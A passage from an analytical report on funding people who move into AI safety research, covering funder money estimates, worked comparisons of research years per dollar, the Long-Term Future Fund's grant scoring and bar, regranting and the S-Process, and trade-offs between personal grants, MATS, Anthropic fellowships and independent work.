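| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Income at 2% a year | $200 million | $1,000 million |
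| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang each year | $125 million | $775 million |

The FTX founders' fortune made up $16.5 billion of the $46 billion. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and sixteen months later it was bankrupt. Without that money, his method still gives an overhang of about $370 million a year, roughly half the figure for the full $46 billion. Yet the LTFF ran short of money in 2023, so Todd's total was a poor guide to whether an independent researcher could get a grant.

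His post said the movement was short of people who could think of large projects, run them or evaluate grants, more than it was short of beginners. He valued one such person as much as a new donor giving over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million. For someone in a junior or supporting role, his range was $400,000 to $4 million. But there were few of these roles, because there were few leaders to create them and few mentors. He counted about 40 advertised in two months, or perhaps 240 a year, and guessed that about 1,000 members early in their careers were looking for one. That is about four candidates for each job, so training one more person is worth much less than $400,000 a year.

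People are making the claim again, with new numbers. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. He was advertising jobs for grantmakers at the time, and he expected each new one to move more than $30 million in the first year. Jeff Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, concludes that donations made sooner will do more good because of the money expected from Anthropic's employees. A reader of Bergal's post argued that if money is about to become plentiful, the field will lack able people, and that their training should start now because it takes time. This plan is sensible if the money arrives, but a large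 part of the expected money is a stake in one company, as it was in 2021.

### A worked comparison

How many years of research does a career-transition grant buy? Let p be the chance that the grant adds a person to the field who would not otherwise have joined, and a the share of researchers who leave each year. The chance that the newcomer is still there in year t is (1 − a)^t. The expected number of research years is

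p × [(1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^T],

where T is the last year in which the research can still be useful.

The following numbers are illustrative. A grant costs $40,000, p is 0.15 and a is 0.10. The alternative is to pay $150,000 for a year of work by an established researcher who would otherwise leave. At that price, $1 million buys 6.7 research years.

| | Useful years 1 to 10 | Useful years 1 to 3 |
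|---|---|---|
| Research years from one grant | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Research years per $1 million | 22 | 9 |
| The same, if a newcomer's year is worth half | 11 | 4.6 |
| Value of p that equals 6.7 per $1 million | about 5% | about 11% |
| The same, if a newcomer's year is worth half | about 9% | about 22% |

Over ten years, funding the newcomers produces much more value than funding the established researcher, and it still produces more if their work is worth half as much. Over three years, it produces more only if their work is nearly as good as the established researcher's. A funder therefore needs to know p to within a few percentage points. But a fund that makes about a hundred grants a year, and cannot observe what its grantees would have done without them, would find it hard to distinguish 5%, 11% and 22%.

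The table also leaves out two factors with opposite effects. The first is the newcomer's salary after the grant ends. If an AI company or a government pays it, a philanthropic funder can perhaps ignore the expense. If the same philanthropists pay it, at $150,000 a year, the ten-year figure drops from 22 to 5.1 and the three-year figure from 9 to 3.9. No value of p can then bring the newcomers up to 6.7, because each of their years costs a full salary plus a share of the grants that recruited them. At a salary of $75,000, the figures would be 8.3 and 5.4.

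However, the table includes all of the newcomer's later years but only one year for the established researcher. A one-year grant sometimes keeps an experienced researcher in the field until they find a job, as the LTFF hoped it would for Shimi. If established researchers then stay for up to three more years, paid by someone else, with the same 10% leaving each year, the grants buy 23 research years per $1 million, slightly more than the newcomers provide over ten years.

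So the calculation favours newcomers mainly when someone else will pay them later, or when the field already has money for every good researcher who wants to stay. In 2021 Todd believed something close to the second condition. At $400,000 a year, the bottom of his range for a junior role, 0.88 research years are worth about $350,000 to a donor, while the grant and later salaries together cost $172,000. In 2023 the LTFF was short of money, so the same reasoning favoured keeping established researchers first.

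### Where the argument fails

A grant fails most obviously when the person would have entered the field anyway, because p is then close to zero however well the career goes. But it can still be useful if it brings someone in sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into the field regardless, but that a fellowship and one of Coefficient's own career grants made him useful much faster. Suppose a $40,000 grant reliably brings someone like him in six months early. It buys half a research year, or 12.5 research years per $1 million, which is more than the three-year figure for newcomers in the table. A funder that thinks little time is left might do better to speed up people already on their way than to look for people who have never considered the field.

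Newcomers also take up the time of people who already do good research. If every grantee needs a day a week from an experienced researcher for six months, that is a tenth of a year each, and $1 million in grants takes up two and a half years of experienced researchers' time. Grantees who leave need as much supervision as those who stay. Over three useful years, this brings the newcomers down from 9 to about 6.6, no better than keeping an established researcher. An hour a week, roughly what Hubinger gave Shimi, would take up very little time by comparison. The supply of mentors may also grow. *AI safety undervalues founders*, whose author helps run MATS and acknowledges the conflict of interest, reports that applications to be a mentor there are growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold. But an application doesn't show that someone can supervise well, and these growth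 rates don't show whether the field has enough mentors.

Counting research years values every newcomer at the average, which could mislead badly if most of the value comes from a few exceptional people. Cotton-Barratt had to exclude a similar case from his rule, in which a single discovery is far larger than the next. In an invented group of 20 newcomers, if one does 20 times as much work as each of the others, that person does just over half of all the work. If that person would have joined without a grant, the number of researchers the funder added falls by only 5%, but its impact falls by about half.

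80,000 Hours sees the same unevenness as a reason to recruit more people, since it makes an additional exceptional person very valuable. It also observes that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. Both points are reasonable, but they are reasons to look for particular people. They give little support to increasing the number of researchers as such, unless a larger intake is the only way to find the exceptional ones. That may be partly true for individual grants, since few funders in 2022 could have known that Hobbhahn would start an organisation.

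Finally, new researchers may not have time to become useful. One reader of Bergal's post, who expects AI to match top human experts around 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. He would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Someone replied that people often go from first interest to useful work in under a year, so most capacity-building still looks good even on very short timelines, with the main exception of work with high-school students.

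Ord's forecast implies a smaller discount. If his 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years is spread evenly and the same rate continues afterward, the ten-year figure falls from 22 research years per $1 million to 18. For anyone who expects only three useful years, the length of training is decisive. If newcomers spend the first two years learning, their figure falls from 9 to 2.7. On that view, a grant for a few months of retraining could still be worthwhile, but a doctorate like Elders's would be worth funding only for the research done during it.

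## How does a funder choose which individuals to pay?

A funder cannot tell from an application form how likely a grant is to add someone to the field who would not otherwise have joined. The LTFF's managers had little time and scored each applicant between −5 and +5 based on a written proposal and sometimes a few references. The LTFF closed in 2026 but left an unusually full account of its procedure. Some of its managers still make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* describes almost the same steps.

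### From application to score

In 2020 the LTFF ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. It then began accepting applications at any time, and *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021) set targets of 21 days for most decisions and 42 days for all of them.

The Long-Term Future Fund first rejected applications that had little to do with its purpose, such as requests for animal shelters. In one round it rejected 33 of 129 applications this way. Each remaining application went to one fund manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score, with zero meaning no impact. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score passed its funding bar, which was 2.9 in August 2023.

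Few of these scores came from an explicit calculation. One fund manager guessed in 2023 that managers wrote out a cost-effectiveness estimate for 5 to 20% of grants. Another had made such estimates for whole classes of grant, including grants to independent researchers, and used rules of thumb for individual cases. A colleague compared each application with an imagined grant that barely deserved funding. If the application cost three times as much as the imagined grant, the colleague asked whether three such grants would do more good.

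These shortcuts work well enough for deciding which applications to fund. They make the scores less useful for later research, because managers scored carefully only near the funding threshold, and a 4 may have meant the same as a 5.

Averaging scores lets an enthusiastic minority get a grant approved, which one participant in a Long-Term Future Fund (2020) question session considered a strength. If three managers give scores of 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3.0, and the grant passes a bar of 2.9 even though two of them scored it below that. One strong opponent can also block a grant that the other two managers want, since scores of 4, 4 and 0 average 2.7.

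By 2023 a single manager read most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Asya Bergal provided a second check as chair, according to her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Applications had risen from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, while managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". An applicant's chances must have depended a good deal on which manager read the application, since the managers disagreed about basic matters such as whether people do good research on their own.

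The median applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days when Bergal wrote, because a few people waited much longer. One applicant reported hearing nothing after about four months and two emails. For someone deciding whether to turn down a job, the risk of a long wait matters more than the median. In early 2025 the fund tried fixed rounds again, with a deadline of 15 February and answers by 31 March, and set a higher bar for anyone who needed a faster decision. EA Funds has not yet promised a response time for the successor fund.

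Managers also had to decide how much to pay. They usually accepted a request close to the fund's norm of 30% below industry pay, and they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. They fairly regularly offered less money to applicants just below the bar for funding. If someone can do the same work for 20% less, each dollar buys 25% more work, which may be enough to get the application approved. After approval, other staff checked that the grant complied with charity law. At the ARM Fund, almost every approved application passes this check.

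### The bar and the marginal grant

An extra dollar donated to a fund goes to the *marginal grant*, the best application the fund would otherwise have turned down, not to its average grant. In August 2023, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh tried to show donors what such grants looked like. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Zhang then wrote fictional grants that blended real applications from each level.

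| Budget for six months | Bar | A fictional grant that the extra money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year: a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning develops a new approach to interpretability |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for nine months: a gifted recent master's graduate works on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a year: a computer science PhD moves into agent foundations, the theory of what agents and goals are |
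| $10M | lower than ever before | $40,000 for six months: a junior software engineer continues alignment research at a research institution |

With the bar at 2.9, the interpretability researcher would have received a grant and the computer scientist would not. Both have doctorates and want a year's stipend, and the computer scientist is asking for $35,000 less. The most obvious difference is that the computer scientist had already received a grant to retrain in machine learning safety and had no substantial results to show for it. The computer scientist's application would probably have passed before November 2022, when the bar was 2.0.

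A decent record was not always enough to win a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2023 list of fictionalised near misses included a request for $50,000 to spend nine months on independent research into lie detectors for language models. The applicant had two workshop papers, one of which had placed in the top three in a competition at a leading conference. An earlier, smaller grant from the fund had gone fairly well, but its results were outside the top 5% of the previous year's grants.

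In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of grant applications it had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, without revealing which were which. One applicant, who had published in major venues, wanted $60,000 for six months of independent research on how language models represent past and future, with the aim of detecting deception. A reader complained that the list was hard to learn from without the verdicts. But the verdicts might have taught him little, since someone who had asked a year earlier to see grants just over the bar was told that they looked much like the rejected ones.

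One common kind of borderline applicant, according to Zhang, is a student or recent graduate of a leading university who asks for 6 to 12 months of funding and has some relevant experience and a mentor who likes the project more than the fund's managers do. He thought the median application of this kind fell a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. Whether these applicants were funded therefore depended largely on the month they applied. They had little reason to take a rejection as a judgement on their ability, though few could have known that they had come close to being funded.

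The exercise is limited because the fictional descriptions contain little about each applicant's suitability, which carried great weight in the real decisions. Zhang and Parikh also warned that the ranking probably did not match any one manager's views. The bar is more precise than the judgement behind it. It rose by 0.4 points in the summer of 2023, but two careful readers could easily differ by more than that about the same applicant.

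### Two short statements

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore a new career. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a CV, a short budget and any university transcripts. Coefficient aims to decide within six weeks, and sometimes holds a brief video interview or consults outside advisers. It has no quota and intends to fund everyone who meets the programme's standard.

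Applicants have to explain how the activity would lead to a career in which they could reduce catastrophic risk. Coefficient accepts that a plan may well fail, but it wants evidence that the applicant has thought about it critically. It also wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down promising people who have found equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees must report other income, and Coefficient may change the grant as a result.

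This test screens out grants that another funder would have made, but someone who would have entered the field anyway, by living on savings or studying at weekends, can still pass it. Bryce Cai, one of the recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles, estimates that without his grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later. He had planned to work through introductory research projects but, with Coefficient's support, dropped them when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. A funder that lets people change their plans in this way is choosing the person at least as much as the plan.

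In May 2026 Coefficient announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact "for the next several weeks" and would make the final decision itself. The notice was still up in early July. It is unclear whether the arrangement is still in place, so a single form submitted in October may not reach both organisations.

### Regrantors and recommenders

Manifund uses regranting, as the FTX Future Fund did. Its regrantors commit parts of their budgets to projects they find promising, and Manifund handles the payments. Each regrantor compares a project with the best other use of their remaining money rather than with a common standard.

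An application that scores 5 with one evaluator and 0 with two others averages 1.7, so the LTFF would have rejected it. Under regranting, it needs only the first evaluator's approval, which makes regranting fast and good for unusual projects. Bergal suggested that the LTFF could become a collection of independent regrantors as one way to relieve the strain on its chair, though she did not expect to push for it.

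The weakness of regranting is that people who see a problem with a project can't stop a regrantor from funding it. Suppose ten regrantors independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is about 40%. This hardly matters for an ordinary stipend, where a mistake only wastes money, but it matters more for work that could speed up AI development.

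The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") to combine several people's judgements without averaging them. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) covers a round with twelve recommenders. Lightspeed Grants, which used the same algorithm, asked each evaluator how much value every project would create at various levels of funding. Additional money usually creates less value as a grant grows. For example, a researcher's first $50,000 may pay for six months of work, while the next $50,000 may pay for a plan that nobody has thought through.

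In a hypothetical example, a funder has $100,000 and trusts two recommenders equally, so each directs $50,000. The numbers are the value each recommender assigns to each successive amount of money.

| | Researcher, first $50,000 | Researcher, next $50,000 | Organisation, first $50,000 | Organisation, next $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Recommender B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
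| Average | 5 | 2 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

A's half goes to the researcher and B's half to the organisation. If the funder averaged the scores instead, the organisation would get everything. If the funder trusted only A, the researcher would still get just $50,000, because A thinks the next $50,000 would do more good at the organisation. A single score for each project could not show that A's preference changes after the first $50,000.

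In practice, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders discuss their evaluations and revise them until the last meeting, and they vote on what to discuss. The funders decide how far to defer to each recommender. In a round that distributed $21.29 million, the funders could also adjust the final amounts, so the algorithm's results were advisory.

A version of this method is open to individuals through Lightcone Commons. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, evaluators there rank projects by priority, and funders split the cost of a shared project in proportion to how much each is giving away.

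Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they recommend. An evaluator earns $800 for recommending a $40,000 stipend and $20,000 for recommending a $1 million grant to an organisation, although the stipend may take nearly as long to assess. This gives evaluators a financial incentive to favour organisations over individuals, which a flat fee for each evaluation would remove. Evaluators may ignore the incentive, and many presumably care more about the results than about the fee.

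The pool of evaluators is also small. Three of the six recommenders the fund named in 2024 are also among the nine the Survival and Flourishing Fund named in 2025. One of them is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times and will also be an evaluator in the first round of the Commons. He may therefore evaluate people in one process whom he has already turned down in the other.

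### Applicants without a record

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said in the fund's 2020 session that most rejected proposals would not have been valuable enough even if the applicant had carried them out well. The fund rejected a smaller number because it had too little evidence that the applicant could do the work. Examples included applicants with no record in the area and no referee whose praise the manager trusted to match how good people turn out to be.

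A proposal mostly shows how well the applicant writes proposals. A referee may have watched the applicant work for months and can compare them with others at the same stage. An evaluator who knows the referee can also recall how that referee's earlier recommendations turned out. Praise from a referee the evaluator doesn't know is much weaker evidence, because applicants choose their own referees and nearly all references are favourable.

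A funder can rely on references even when an applicant has a record. The LTFF's April 2023 report includes a grant of $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical approach to alignment. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated it, had engaged little with the central work and could not find anyone to explain it to him simply, so he relied on good references and on her contributions to other discussions. Habryka had also expected little insight from Alexander Turner's line of research, but Turner kept producing more than he expected, and those results persuaded him. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020, about the same in each of the next two years, and then approved $220,000 for a full year.

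Starting small like this is probably the best way to handle an applicant with no track record. An evaluator can learn more from six months of work than from any reference, and the grantee gets something to show an employer. Adam Gleave argued in 2020 that employers avoid applicants who might turn out either very good or very bad, because firing people is costly, and that a grant can show which they are. But someone still has to approve the first grant, and personal connections help most at that stage.

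Funders have sometimes chosen evaluators for their connections. Lightcone Infrastructure selected about five evaluators for Lightspeed Grants partly because their networks included applicants and referees. Such connections save time and probably improve the average decision, but they also give applicants who have worked near someone the evaluators know a better chance than equally able applicants who haven't. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, had become sceptical of moving money mainly "within existing social circles with relatively little supervision", particularly after the collapse of FTX. Funds rarely learn what became of the people they refused, so they can keep missing good outsiders without noticing.

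The former manager wanted the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to hire people with more time and less expertise. Parikh took nearly the opposite view when he closed the fund, arguing in the LTFF announcement that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on technical work or building organisations to form deep views of their own. Both may be right about different applicants. Judging a new approach to alignment takes expertise, while checking whether an unknown graduate from another country is any good mostly takes phone calls and time. Most applicants for career-transition grants are more like the unknown graduate.

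### Many failures, a few successes

*Hits-based giving* means accepting that many grants will fail in return for a few very large successes. The ARM Fund compares it to venture capital, and EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to return little or nothing.

A fund that only makes grants likely to succeed can miss a better portfolio of riskier ones. Suppose a fund spends $400,000 on ten grants of $40,000, and nine achieve nothing but one leads to research worth $1 million. Ten safe grants of the same size that each led to $50,000 worth of research would have produced half as much value.

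The argument depends on failed grants losing only the money. A venture capitalist can lose no more than the investment, but a bad grant can do harm, so the ARM Fund screens out work with a high enough chance of doing serious damage, such as research that significantly speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. A fund also has to stop paying for work that fails, which is why the LTFF set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants in 2020.

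Donors face a larger difficulty in judging whether the fund is any good. Suppose two funders each make 100 grants a year, and large successes make up 2% of one funder's grants and 1% of the other's, so the first is twice as good. In any one year, the better funder still has a 13% chance of having no large success and about a 39% chance of doing no better than the other. Over 820 grants each, roughly the number that the LTFF made in its lifetime, the chance that it does no better is still about 6%. This assumes that everyone can recognise a large success and agree on which grant produced it.

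By the time a fund has made that many grants, other people may be running it. Turnover among the LTFF's managers was high, and Parikh gave a similar reason for not passing on the fund's name, saying that its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which a new team would not inherit. So a donor has little evidence by which to judge a new fund, and a manager with poor judgement can explain years of failures as an expected result of hits-based giving.

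There is also some doubt about how far the LTFF practised it. In the 2020 session, one donor said that none of that year's grants looked obviously foolish to him, and he suspected that managers were favouring grants they could easily defend in public. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards safer grants and thought it had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot". Gleave saw benefits in grants that outsiders can understand, because they make a fund easier to hold to account.

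Closer follow-up would help donors tell bad luck from bad judgement. In 2020 every LTFF grantee had to submit a progress report, but managers examined the work in detail only when a grantee applied for renewal, and they expected most not to apply. The managers also didn't make formal forecasts. Habryka had found that writing a useful set for his own organisation took 5 to 10 hours, which is far too long for a small grant.

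Someone in the same session proposed an easier method. Before making a grant, each manager would estimate the chance that a trusted outsider would rate it at least 7 out of 10 a year later. A fund making 100 grants a year could then check 100 predictions instead of waiting for one or two large successes. The ratings would still be opinions, and an outsider from the same social circle might share the managers' mistakes.

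## Is a researcher better off with a personal grant or a place in a programme?

A funder can support a researcher by paying their living costs directly, or by funding a place in a mentored fellowship, a doctorate, or a job at an organisation it supports. These routes differ in pay, but they differ more in how long the money lasts, who supervises the work and who chooses the topic.

### What each route offers

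Fellows in the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 will receive $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, or $19,200, plus housing, travel, an office and weekday meals, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. They will meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager will help them plan the project and deal with obstacles. MATS's call for applications also lists a monthly computing budget of up to $16,000 for technical fellows and $8,000 for the others. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000 for the whole programme, so the stipend has risen by 28% and the maximum computing budget for technical fellows has quadrupled.

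Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays twice the LTFF's usual rate. A job description for the 2026 cohorts offers $3,850 a week, which is about $67,000 in all, or $200,000 a year. The MATS stipend comes to $83,000 a year, somewhat less than the LTFF's rate, but free housing in Berkeley or London probably makes up the difference.

This report has only old figures for doctorates. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in 2021 that one Oxford student in machine learning had a stipend of £15,000 a year, about $21,000 at the time.

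| Route | Pay | Length | Supervision | Computing | Who chooses the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grant | About $100,000 a year at the LTFF's rate | Usually 3–12 months | None, unless the grantee finds it | Comes out of the grant | The grantee |
| MATS | $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals | 12 weeks, often 6–12 months more | At least an hour a week | Up to $16,000 a month | Fellow and mentor, within the mentor's agenda |
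| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 a week | 4 months | Anthropic researchers | About $15,000 a month | Fellows choose among mentors' ideas |
| Doctorate | £15,000 a year (Oxford, 2021) | Several years | An academic supervisor | About two GPUs per student in one Cambridge lab (2021) | Student and supervisor |
| Job | A salary and benefits | Open-ended | A manager | The employer's | Mostly the employer |

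For researchers who run experiments, computing may matter more than pay. A technical fellow at MATS can spend $48,000 on computing in three months. The LTFF's average grant in 2023–24 was smaller, at $38,000, and most of those grants also had to cover living costs. Researchers who work with pen and paper lose little without a computing budget.

The routes also differ in what happens when the funding ends. A personal grant has no built-in next step, whereas MATS arranges a funded extension for fellows who have a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, and roughly 75% of all fellows stay on, so nearly all of them must apply if the two figures describe the same cohorts. According to an older edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows once had to raise this money themselves midway through the programme, which helps explain why more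 than two-thirds of a typical cohort applied to the LTFF. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to full-time safety work at the company.

### Working alone

John Wentworth gives the most favourable account of personal grants. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he expected to make about $90,000 that year. He set his own agenda, spent about a day on each grant application and usually had an answer in a month. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* also praises the freedom to set one's own agenda, and describes two months of moving between subfields, with a week or two on each problem.

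Wentworth's one-day applications depended on a lot of earlier work. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. In between, he tried several things and wrote publicly about his ideas. He advises others to do the same before they apply. He also warns that self-employed researchers have to work out for themselves what to do and why anyone should pay for it.

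*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes how Richard Möhn tried for four years to enter the field from Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and gave up. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover his social insurance and savings for periods without income. He lived far from other researchers and missed the best chances to meet them. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams try out research projects, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and gave his proposal to a team, but he could not raise the money to take part. The LTFF and another fund turned him down.

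He blames his own decisions more than the funders. His highest degree was a bachelor's in computer science, and he tried to produce results and get hired before he had learned enough machine learning. He also jumped between areas, so he started each project from scratch. A supervisor might well have pointed out both mistakes in the first year.

Lack of feedback wears people down too. Möhn knew when his software worked, but he always doubted whether his research was useful. One reader of Wentworth's post warned newcomers that good ideas may attract little interest on the forums where independent researchers publish, and advised them not to tie their self-worth to the response.

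### Renewals, tax and visas

Jackson Wagner, who was considering leaving ordinary employment, asked grantees how they managed (*Grantees*, 2022), and their replies disagreed about job security. Steven Byrnes, an independent alignment researcher, argued that someone who gets a grant one year should be able to get another the next, with more experience and better connections. His own grants had always been renewed well before the money ran out. Linchuan Zhang thought this too optimistic for a first grant. Zhang argued that funders often pay a beginner to test whether the work suits them, and that a 20% chance that the person will be outstanding can justify the test, so most people who receive such a grant should not expect a second.

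Short grants make this worse. Suppose a good researcher has an 80% chance of getting each renewal. Two years of work takes one renewal on one-year grants but three on six-month grants, and the chance of getting all three is only 51%. The LTFF took 54 days on average to answer, so a researcher with six months of money also had to reapply after about four months, with only four months of results to show. Some researchers do get longer support. *Understanding trust project update* describes one who obtained funding in 2025 for both that year and the next.

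A grant is also worth less than a salary of the same size, at least in the United States. Byrnes found it "considerably worse" even before counting benefits, because a self-employed person pays the employer's share of payroll tax as well as their own. He bought his own health plan and disability insurance and saved for retirement himself. Grantees also can't claim the unemployment insurance that American employees can usually get when they lose a job. But one commenter guessed that a $50,000 salary costs an employer $75,000 to $100,000, so a funder can afford to make the grant larger than the salary it replaces.

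Tax rules vary elsewhere. Gavin Taylor's tax lawyer in Brazil concluded that his LTFF grant was exempt, as a scholarship would be. Sweden has a similar exemption, but only for lump sums. In Australia the exemption covers full-time students, so Jay Bailey, who was retraining on his own, had to pay tax. He pointed out that if his grant had been exempt, a few minutes of checking could have saved the LTFF tens of thousands of dollars.

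People who can easily return to well-paid work carry less risk. One parent of two, writing in *Grantees*, had been afraid of short grants but decided the fear was irrational, because they were over 90% confident of finding a full-time job within a week or two of the money running out. Möhn, who wanted to work remotely from Kagoshima, had fewer options.

Visas can rule out a personal grant. *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US* describes a Canadian researcher who could spend two years in London without a regular job but would need one to stay longer. Fellowships only partly solve this. MATS provides J-1 visas, which cover exchange visitors to the United States, but offers no visa support for its London office. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its employees but not for its fellows. Because the fellowship does not count as employment, Manifund's *Visa fee support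 for Australian researcher to join a fellowship with Anthropic* seeks $4,000 from donors so that a published machine learning researcher can take up a place in Britain.

### Shared offices and fiscal sponsors

A shared office gives independent researchers some of the colleagues they lack. *Retrospective* describes a researcher who had spent weeks talking through half-formed ideas and was getting restless. Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, who worked from the LISA office in London, offered to spend a weekend building a first version of the experiment with the researcher. It worked well enough that the researcher could see what to do next. Such help costs an office almost nothing, but someone working at home far from London would have had to find Balesni and ask for it.

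A *fiscal sponsor* is a charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* explains that the sponsor holds the money, provides contracts, lets the researcher pay salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose. This gives an individual access to funders that only pay charities. Byrnes mentions "virtual research institutes" that do something similar and keep a share of every grant. Neither an office nor a sponsor makes the next grant more certain, and a sponsor doesn't comment on drafts.

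### The case for caution

Adam Gleave wrote in 2021 that he set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research, because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate, talked to Evan Hubinger every week and was working independently only until he found a job. Möhn had much less research training than Shimi and too little feedback, and no organisation he knew of would hire him remotely.

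Wentworth also fits Gleave's conditions badly. He never went to graduate school and had no plan to join anyone. Yet four of the LTFF's six managers gave his application the highest possible score, in the same round as Shimi's grant. His earlier work was better evidence that he could work alone than a doctorate would have been.

Critics took Gleave's remark to mean that the fund was sceptical of independent researchers. Oliver Habryka said this was not his view, and that he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many of them. He expected independent researchers to produce much excellent work. But he thought independent research was a trap for some people, one that wastes their ability and can make them miserable, so a funder should think carefully before paying for it. A colleague added that the fund wanted to avoid paying people to work alone when they would do much better in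 an organisation.

One critic answered that applicants know their own psychology and prospects better than a busy grantmaker does. That is true of people who have already worked alone for a while, but a first-time applicant may have no idea how they will cope, and the fund's managers had seen many people try working alone. The critic also suggested telling grantees that they may stop at any time and return the remaining money. The fund thought it had done this a few times, and it seems an easy way to let people leave a grant that turns out to be a mistake.

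Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and also makes grants through Manifund, is cautious for a different reason. When asked about no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years for able young researchers, he said he was not sure they would be the right choice even if he had much more money to give away. The recipients might lack mentors, useful feedback, people to support them and, where the work needs it, access to frontier models. MATS supplies most of these, so one would expect Kidd to value them. Möhn's account suggests he is right at least about feedback.

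*Some advice on independent research* presents the same worry as a paradox: people who are good enough to work alone could usually get a job, and people who can't get a job will probably not succeed alone. It still finds several cases where a grant makes sense: no organisation works on the topic, the person needs to learn something before applying for a job, or the person is between jobs. Most of these cases are temporary, as Shimi's was, and only a neglected topic gives someone a reason to stay independent for years.

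### The case for long support and few demands

Wentworth thinks the neglected topics are the important ones. He argues that alignment has no agreed way to frame its problems, let alone solve them, and needs people who are not committed to senior researchers' plans. He compares it to optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Independence has a drawback here too, because these researchers must spend a lot of time explaining their approach to people who don't share it.

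A fellowship is a poor place for this kind of work if the mentor's agenda sets the topic. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it. MATS has a theory track and says it wants to support new ideas, but it also organises its groups around mentors' agendas. Kidd has acknowledged that talented newcomers who want to do unconventional theoretical work have few mentors, jobs or grants open to them.

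Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants funders to commit to such people for at least two years and ask for fewer results. After at least a year of occasional mentoring, experienced alignment researchers would choose whom to support based on how each candidate's thinking had developed. A good criticism of an existing approach would count as much as a new proposal. In one version, each established researcher could name five people for two years of support. If 20 researchers did so and each recipient got $100,000 a year, the scheme would cost $20 million over the two years. That is about 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so money is not the main obstacle.

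Benson-Tilsen also criticised the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, through which the Future of Life Institute funds doctorates. It required only about one page of reporting a year, but applicants needed a technical description of the research and a supervisor who would support it. He argued that nobody can write a specification for an idea that doesn't exist yet. Of roughly a dozen professors on the institute's list whose work he knew at all, he guessed that one or two would gladly supervise truly exploratory research, though he said he could be wrong.

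A former MATS fellow replied that funders had already tried supporting unknown young people, including him, and that no research had yet changed the field. Many in his cohort received grants after the programme, and relatively little seemed to have come of them. He took this as a small reason to raise the bar for funding. It is only a small reason because a funder that backs long shots can easily go a year or more without a large success. Benson-Tilsen added that most of these grants were too short and too tied to results to test his proposal.

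The former fellow's better objection came from his own experience. He had spent too long searching for new ideas before he understood why the old ones failed, and he expected others to make the same mistake. Benson-Tilsen answered that established researchers would mostly choose people who grasped this, and the former fellow said he was convinced.

Kidd and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than it first appears, because Kidd objects to stipends without mentors and Benson-Tilsen's plan includes mentors. They still disagree about whether a young researcher should have to show a paper or a project plan within months. But Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is so hard that funders would do better to help delay advanced AI or improve human intelligence than to fund his plan.

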